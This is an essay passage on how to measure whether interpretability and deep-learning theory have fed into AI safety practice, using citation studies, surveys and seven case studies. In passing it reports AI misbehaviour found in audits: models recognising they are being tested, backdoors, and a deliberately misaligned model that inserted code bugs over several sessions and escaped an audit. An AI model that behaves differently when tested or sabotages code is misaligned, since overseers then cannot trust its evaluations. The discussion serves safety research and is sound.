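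Methods have improved since then, but mostly for narrow questions. The US government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research. In *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, Mohsin (2026) says that evaluators "rarely, if ever" rigorously establish what would have happened without a given research investment.

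### Counting the influence of interpretability

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied how interpretability research had influenced natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. They included all work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, which they called "interpretability and analysis". This covers mechanistic interpretability as well as tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its limitations.

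They started with every paper at the field's two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023. They then added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, which gave a graph of 185,384 papers. The conferences had already sorted their own papers by topic. For the rest, the researchers trained a program to guess the topic from the title and abstract. It was right 78% of the time in one check and 88% in another.

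A few famous papers receive a large share of all citations, so averages can mislead. Mosbach and colleagues used the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Suppose the papers in one group have 4, 5 and 9 citations, and those in another have 2, 3 and 100. The second group's average is 35 and the first group's is 6, but the first group's paper has more citations in six of the nine possible pairings, so its index is 67%. In 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

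Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the same was true of many other topics. Interpretability was the second most central topic, after large language models, as measured by how often a paper lay on the shortest chain of citations between two others. A central paper connects different parts of the field, but a widely cited survey can do that without changing anyone's work.

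To find out what the citations meant, the researchers read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers. These were the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, and 456 papers that one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to identify "highly influential" citations. More than a third of the influenced papers on other topics proposed new methods. The researchers took this as evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

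Some of these examples depend on the broad definition of interpretability. For instance, papers on new methods for reducing bias often cited datasets that test language models for stereotypes. Reducing bias is a plausible safety benefit, but these datasets test behaviour and don't involve looking inside a model. Someone who separates interpretability from behavioural evaluation would credit this benefit to evaluation.

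The field's most prominent work depended less on interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that such papers acknowledge interpretability findings but are probably not driven by them.

In a survey of 138 people between March and June 2024, 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability. Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Only nine said it had no effect on their work. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do.

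Only the survey part of the study directly asks what would have happened otherwise. The answer "slower" is a claim about time gained, as in Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. But the survey did not ask how much slower, and the researchers deliberately left "progress" undefined so that respondents could use their own idea of it. One respondent complained that the questions asked whether interpretability helped at all, when the important question was whether it was the best use of limited time and money.

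People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better. Insiders may also be thinking of an average paper while outsiders think of the few famous ones. That would matter to a funder, who usually has to pay for many average papers to get a famous one.

The study is a weaker guide to AI safety. Respondents thought interpretability mattered least for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, which included only one industry practitioner who was not a researcher. The researchers also warn that their graph may miss influential work on mechanistic interpretability, much of which appears on company blogs, on the Alignment Forum and at machine-learning conferences. Safety researchers are most likely to publish and read in these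 places.

### Influence through vocabulary

Some influential interpretability papers changed how researchers describe a model. Mosbach and colleagues give two examples, both from 2021. Elhage and colleagues, in an earlier paper than the one on superposition, described the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a "residual stream", the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Mor Geva and colleagues described some layers as "key-value memories". Such a layer computes

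FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the input. Each key kᵢ is a pattern to look for in the input, f turns the strength of the match into a number, and vᵢ is the value the layer adds to the stream when it finds the pattern. The formula was already standard. Geva and colleagues proposed a way to read it, and that reading suggested that a model might store a fact in an identifiable place, where someone could change it.

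Other researchers built methods that do this. In simplified form, let a be the list of match strengths for a particular fact, and let W be the grid whose columns are the values, so that the layer returns Wa. To make it return v* instead, change the grid to

W′ = W + (v* − Wa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then W′a = v*, and any list of match strengths at right angles to a gives the same result as before. Someone who thought of the layer only as a matrix multiplication could have derived this formula but would have had less reason to try it.

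This kind of influence is hard to measure. Once a term such as "residual stream" becomes common, people use it without citing the paper that introduced it, so citation graphs miss these uses. The survey captured some of this influence by asking how often people used concepts from interpretability. The typical respondent outside the subfield answered "sometimes". But people may not know where a concept came from, and using it doesn't show that they would have acted differently without it. There is better evidence in some cases. The "key-value" reading led to particular editing methods, and Sharkey and colleagues said that the toy model of superposition led them to try sparse autoencoders.

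### Actions that would not have happened otherwise

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They define an action as a decision that a person makes in response to an interpretability finding and that "would not have been taken otherwise". The action must also serve a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. By this definition, a company that would have changed its training anyway has not taken an action, even if it cites an interpretability paper when making the change.

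Some writers cite a 2024 study to argue that the influence of interpretability papers is "predominantly conceptual", because most citations do not credit a change to training, architecture or evaluation. This is partly fair, since other papers cited influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. But the study's citation labels cover only these three purposes and do not record whether anyone changed a model's training. The study also presents new methods as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has no influence, so either side could cite it.

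Orgad and colleagues rate research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies what someone should do. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, while exact instructions score high. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether the action helps. A paper can be concrete without being validated, for example if it recommends a cheaper training method that nobody has tried.

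One successful case they describe is latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues developed using findings about how models represent concepts internally. The method disturbs those internal representations during training, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses trick prompts, so that the model learns to behave well even under attacks nobody has thought of. It removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and made models more robust.

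Geva and colleagues' key-value paper scores low on both scales because it recommended no specific action, while the editing methods that built on it score high. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is essential, but the scales rate each paper separately and give it no credit for later work that builds on it. Someone who used them to distribute funding could therefore fund the editing methods and stop funding the kind of work they came from.

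The scales also don't test the counterfactual in the definition. A validated method may have no users, or someone else might soon have found it. Orgad and colleagues note that the field gives researchers little reward for showing practical value. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers marked 21.8% of submitted papers as not actionable enough.

### Measuring the influence on one safety audit

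Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, shows how these methods might work on a real safety practice. A team using Hindsight's approach would interview the auditors and trace their tools back through earlier research. This would probably work well, because the people are easy to find and the events are recent. The result would depend on how far back the team looked. A five-year limit would include the toy model of superposition but miss the 2013 work on directions in a network's activations.

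A citation graph of conference papers would probably miss the audit, because Anthropic described it in a system card. The graph could show how often other researchers cite work on steering vectors, but not whether a developer used that work before a release. A survey could include the auditors, but they had developed some of the tools and would be judging their own work.

Orgad and colleagues list an interpretability analysis in a Claude safety audit among their concrete and validated examples. Whether the Sonnet 4.5 audit meets their definition of an action depends on which decision is considered. Anthropic concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic, but it might well have reached that conclusion from the transcripts alone, since the model's remarks had already suggested that it sometimes recognised it was being tested. The estimate of how much misbehaviour the tests had missed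 is a better candidate, because the auditors got it by changing the model's activations.

A controlled comparison can measure a tool's effect more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator with and without a tool, using the runs without it as the baseline. The comparison works because the question is narrow and the researchers could repeat each investigation. It can't show whether another group would have invented the tool a year later.

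## How definitions make transfer look rare or common

A controlled comparison can show that a tool helped an auditor, but not whether theory contributed to the tool or how often theory produces such tools. Seven cases show how much the number of transfers from theory to safety practice depends on the definitions of theory, safety practice and influence.

### Seven cases and three choices

Theory can mean only theorems and numerical predictions derived from the training rule, or it can mean any model, law or general argument that explains something and guides what people do.

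Safety practice can mean only the training, filters and monitors that safeguard a deployed model, or it can also include evaluations, research priorities and vocabulary.

A piece of theory can influence a practice in three increasingly strong senses. It is an ancestor of the practice if it appears anywhere in the practice's history. It is used if people relied on the result itself, and necessary if the practice would have appeared later or not at all without the theory.

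All seven cases pass the wide test for theory, and in all seven, something developers do can be traced back to the theory, at least indirectly. The other answers vary. A question mark in the table means informed people would disagree, and the word before it is the better-supported answer.

| Case | Theory that might get the credit | Narrow theory | Deployed safeguard | Wider safety practice | Used | Necessary |
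|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and sparse autoencoders | The toy model | no? | no? | yes | yes | no? |
| Reward overoptimization | Goodhart's law and the fitted reward laws | no | no | yes | yes? | no |
| Mu-parameterization (µP) | Infinite-width analysis | yes | no | no? | yes | no? |
| Subliminal learning | The theorem about shared starting weights | yes | no | yes | no? | no |
| Sonnet 4.5 audit | The idea that concepts are directions | no | no | yes | yes | yes? |
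| Hidden-objective audit | Superposition, by way of sparse autoencoders | no? | no | yes | yes | no? |
| Human-feedback training | Christiano's argument for learning from human judgments | no | yes | yes | yes | no? |

Only µP and subliminal learning rest on theory in the narrow sense, and neither has produced a safeguard. Readers could change µP's "no?" under wider practice to "yes" if they think its cheaper tuning frees money for testing.

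For subliminal learning, the doubt is about what the theorem contributed. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) warn developers that filtering may not stop a bad trait from spreading, but they base this warning on their experiments, not on the theorem. They had failed to detect the hidden traits, both with language models and by reading the data themselves.

The warning has affected priorities. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) cites the finding as a reason for more thorough safety checks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, treats it as known that a model trained on another model's outputs often picks up that model's tendencies, and expects future safety work to allow for this. Anthropic could have learned this from ordinary experience or from Cloud and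 colleagues. A safeguard is still some way off, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), published in August, only suggests possible methods for auditing the data.

The risk update also shows why the entry for reward overoptimization is debatable. Anthropic uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to pass a particular alignment test without behaving better elsewhere. To avoid this, the company doesn't train directly against its audits and monitors. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate small test and use it to develop the fix. The term comes from Goodhart's law, so Anthropic is using theory in the wide sense. But the rule doesn't need the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, and Anthropic itself compares it to the ordinary machine-learning practice of holding out some test data.

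The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the only case with a "yes?" for necessity, because the auditors got their estimate of hidden misbehaviour by changing the model's activations. Anthropic now uses this technique routinely. When its staff suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. However, they relied mainly on monitoring real use inside the company, where there was no test for the model to recognise. Readers who think such monitoring would also have been enough for Sonnet 4.5 would change the entry to "no". The audit's effect on priorities is clearer, because Nanda, who works at a rival company, names it among the cases that influenced his views on how to choose interpretability research.

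Anthropic has also made exercises like the hidden-objective audit part of its practice. By April 2026 it had tested its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models four times. In the latest exercise, the model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same external memory file, and the audit missed this behavior.

Confirming a finding with other methods makes it more believable but can make the tool that produced it look less necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to confirm what their tool revealed about Claude Opus 4.6, so a critic can ask why those methods wouldn't have been enough. A fair answer depends on whether anyone would have known where to apply them without the tool.

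### Which choice changes the count most

A case counts as a transfer if the answer is yes under every chosen definition. The second column below gives the count using the better-supported answers. The third gives the range of counts, from deciding every disputed entry against theory to deciding every one in its favour.

| Definitions | Transfers out of 7 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Widest: wide theory, wide practice, ancestor | 6 | 6–7 |
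| Same, but narrow theory | 1 | 1–4 |
| Same, but deployed safeguards only | 1 | 1–2 |
| Same, but used | 5 | 4–7 |
| Same, but necessary | 1 | 0–5 |
| Narrowest: narrow theory, deployed safeguards, necessary | 0 | 0–1 |

Three stricter definitions each cut the number of transfers from six to one, but a different case remains each time. Subliminal learning remains if theory is defined narrowly, human-feedback training if practice means only deployed safeguards, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit if the contribution must have been necessary. Requiring use instead of ancestry removes only subliminal learning.

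The three definitions that cut the count most differ in their ranges. If only deployed safeguards count, the total is at most two, even if every disputed entry is credited to theory. If theory's influence must have been necessary, the total can be anything from zero to five, so most of the room for honest disagreement is there. In these cases, the meaning of "safety practice" matters at least as much as the meaning of "theory", which takes up much of the argument about whether theory has helped safety.

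Under the widest definitions, one strict choice is enough to remove most of the cases, but under the narrowest, relaxing any one choice still gives a count of zero on the better-supported answers. A sceptic who is strict about all three choices can therefore concede any one of them and still report that nothing has transferred.

The total also depends on how cases are listed. Superposition appears in two rows, once for sparse autoencoders and once for the hidden-objective audit in which teams used them. Merging the rows would lower the widest count by one. Shapley shares similarly depend on how contributors are listed.

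### Two denominators

The seven cases are results that people already argue about, not a random sample, so six out of seven is not a success rate. A rate could be either the share of all theory papers that reached practice or the share of all practices that have theory behind them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that theorists have published 1,000 papers and that developers rely on ten safety practices. Five of the papers each contributed to one practice, and two contributed to the same one, so four practices came partly from theory. A critic who counts papers finds that 0.5% of them reached practice, while a defender who counts practices finds that 40% of them came partly from theory.

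The two percentages are tied together. Let T be the number of papers and P the number of practices. Let q be the share of practices with a theoretical ancestor, and k the average number of papers behind each of those. If no paper feeds more than one practice, the share of papers that reach practice is

k · q · P / T

which here is 1.25 × 0.4 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.005. If theory stood behind all ten practices, the share would still be only 1.25%. A field with far more papers than there are practices to influence will always have a low rate when someone starts with the papers. If theorists wrote another 1,000 papers and none reached practice, the rate would halve, while the 40% would stay where it was.

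A figure of 0.5% therefore means little without the same figure for other kinds of work. Suppose experimenters published 10,000 papers, of which 20 reached practice, and those 20 contributed to eight of the ten practices. (Some practices draw on both theory and experiment.) Experiment then looks twice as important as theory if we start from the practices, but its rate per paper is 0.2%, less than half of theory's. A funder choosing between one more theory paper and one more experiment should care more about the rate per paper, though that rate doesn't measure how much each success was worth. Someone asking whether safety work could have done without theory should start from the practices, and then check whether each paper they draw on was necessary.

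In medicine, Comroe and Dripps started with successful treatments and looked for the research behind them. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study that started with the research. It followed 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use.

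The success rate of those articles was 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on what counts as reaching the clinic. Counting trials instead of licences in medicine is much like counting evaluations as well as deployed safeguards in AI.

### Time and selection

Results take time to be used, and a growing field always has many recent ones. If 600 of the 1,000 hypothetical theory papers came out in the last three years, too recently for anyone to have used them, the fair rate is 5 in 400, or 1.25%. This is still small, but it is two and a half times the original 0.5%.

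*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* covers 281 therapies for which at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% approval. Adding the newer therapies lowered these proportions only slightly. In this sample, the transfer rate therefore depended far more on which stage counted as success than on how long therapies had been given to reach it. Approval rates also varied by field, with 20% of the cancer therapies approved against 1% of those for circulatory diseases, although there were only 15 cancer therapies.

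Simon and colleagues reasonably ask for patience with deep learning theory, but without a deadline no record could ever count against the theory. They go some way towards setting one by listing ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws from first principles and explaining why some optimisers work better than others. A sceptic could check the list in 2036. None of the ten is a safety practice, though formally defining a network's features comes closest, so even if a theory solved them all, its results would still have to be applied in safety work.

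Short time horizons cause the opposite error, because they miss transfer that takes longer. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now favours research that should prove useful within 18 months. The toy model of superposition appeared in 2022 and the audits that used sparse autoencoders came in 2025, so anyone who had judged the toy model after 18 months would have recorded a failure.

Selecting famous successes is another way to overstate how often research transfers, as in Potts's list of fields that looked useless until they suddenly mattered. Someone can accept such a list without believing that transfer is common. In *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (2010), Ray Greek and Jean Greek, who oppose experiments on sentient animals, credit basic research with transistors, X-rays, nuclear power and satellite navigation. They still argue that basic research on animals rarely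 leads to cures, and they ask for data in place of anecdotes.

Samples of failures can also mislead. The 101 articles that Ioannidis discusses all made large promises in prestigious journals, so they might have done better than ordinary basic research, or their writers might have been prone to exaggerate. Within the sample, articles with an industry author were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments on humans. Industry involvement may not be the cause, since companies may have joined the projects that already looked most promising. But if AI is similar, a count that excludes theory written inside companies misses the papers most likely to reach practice. LawrenceC's report of what engineers think has this gap because it covers only academic theories.

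### Labels that change after the result is known

Suppose that engineers now use three of the five invented papers every day, and that people have started to call those three engineering instead of theory. The share of theory papers that reached practice falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the share of practices with a theoretical ancestor falls from 40% to 10%, although only the labels changed. If people relabel every idea as soon as it works, theory will seem to have contributed nothing, however much it did contribute.

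Potts objects to critics who hold that interpretability is only analysis, so that once a researcher uses an analysis to improve a model, the improvement belongs to some other field. He replies that they define interpretability too narrowly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's researchers also placed a success, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, outside their own field. But they did so because the audit added little understanding, a reason that didn't depend on its success, so this was a fair use of a narrow definition.

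Defenders, by contrast, tend to claim any careful analysis as interpretability. Potts, who counts even free-form analysis as interpretability, also writes that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If both claims are right, interpretability gets credit for every major advance in AI, including those by people who never thought they were doing it, and no evidence could show that it had failed.

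Simon and colleagues stretch "theory" in the same way when they list its practical uses. Their list includes "theoretically motivated optimizers" and the scaling laws, which nobody has derived. Yet in their list of open problems, they say it is fundamentally unclear why some optimisers work better than others. Theory helped inspire these optimisers, but that doesn't show it was right about why they work.

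Both habits are hard to catch because the person applying the label already knows what the paper led to. One remedy is to classify each paper by what it contained when it was published. Two people could do this separately, without looking up what the paper led to, and report how often they agreed. They would recognise the famous papers, but most of the 1,000 would be unfamiliar.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

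Two people could agree about who derived µP, which companies use it and how much computing power it saves, and still disagree about whether theory has transferred to safety practice. Their disagreement can seem to be only about words.

Retelling a case without the contested words is a good way to check whether a disagreement is verbal. Researchers worked out when a very small network stores overlapping features. Others read this and trained a second kind of network to separate such features in language models. Auditors later used that tool, along with several others, to find an objective that their colleagues had planted in a model. Much of the disagreement between Potts and LawrenceC is verbal, because both could accept every sentence of this account, though one might call it a success for interpretability and the other a success for simple models over theory.

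Some disagreement remains, however, because we can't settle by choosing a definition whether anyone would have trained those tools as soon without the small network, or whether the auditors would have found the objective without the tools. These questions belong to the last column of the first table, where five of the seven entries have a question mark.

Definitions also affect funding. According to the *Academia Europaea Position Paper on Translational Medicine*, scientists in some places have found it much harder to get a grant for purely basic physiology than for work with potential clinical value. "Translational medicine" emerged as a category in the 1990s, and 32 journals now have "translational" in their titles, though researchers keep revising what it means. A physiologist who needs a grant therefore has a reason to describe the same experiments as translational, and a mathematician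 who wants AI safety funding has a similar reason to describe the same work as safety research.

The most expensive mistake is to count transfers under one definition and use the count to decide funding for work that fits a different one. The widest definition gives six transfers, including human-feedback training, for which the theory was an argument in plain language. A funder who takes the six as a reason to pay for more analysis of infinitely wide networks is relying on successes that mostly came from other kinds of work. A funder who stops paying for toy models because the narrowest definition gives zero makes the same mistake, since that definition excluded toy models from the start. In a more careful review, LawrenceC asks whether Simon and colleagues have shown that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, and judges the usefulness of learning mechanics mainly by what it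 has produced.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Someone who says that theory has, or has not, contributed to AI safety should be able to state the following:

1. Which works count as theory, by a rule that a stranger could apply without knowing what became of them.
2. Which practices count as safety, and whether an evaluation or a change of priorities is enough.
3. Whether the count starts with papers or with practices, and how the people counting chose their list.
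4. Whether the influence is ancestry, use or necessity, and what evidence would show it.
5. Which years of research the count covers, and the date on which it stops waiting for results.
6. What other kind of work provides the comparison.

"Theory has done little for safety" leaves all six open. A testable version might be "Fewer than 1 in 200 of the papers on the mathematics of training that appeared at the main machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2022 will have supplied a method or a number that a developer names in a published safety document by the end of 2028. Experimental papers from the same conferences will have done so at least twice as often." Anyone with the papers and the documents could check both claims. The count would miss whatever companies use without publishing, which may be a lot.

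Claims that a result was necessary also have to say what would have happened without it, and how much later. "Without the toy model of superposition, nobody would have applied dictionary learning to a language model before 2025" is specific enough to check, and it is false, because Yun and colleagues had done so in 2021. "Without it, safety researchers would not have taken up the method before 2025" is consistent with that evidence. Testing it would require asking the groups that trained sparse autoencoders in 2023 why they tried the method and what they had been planning to do instead.
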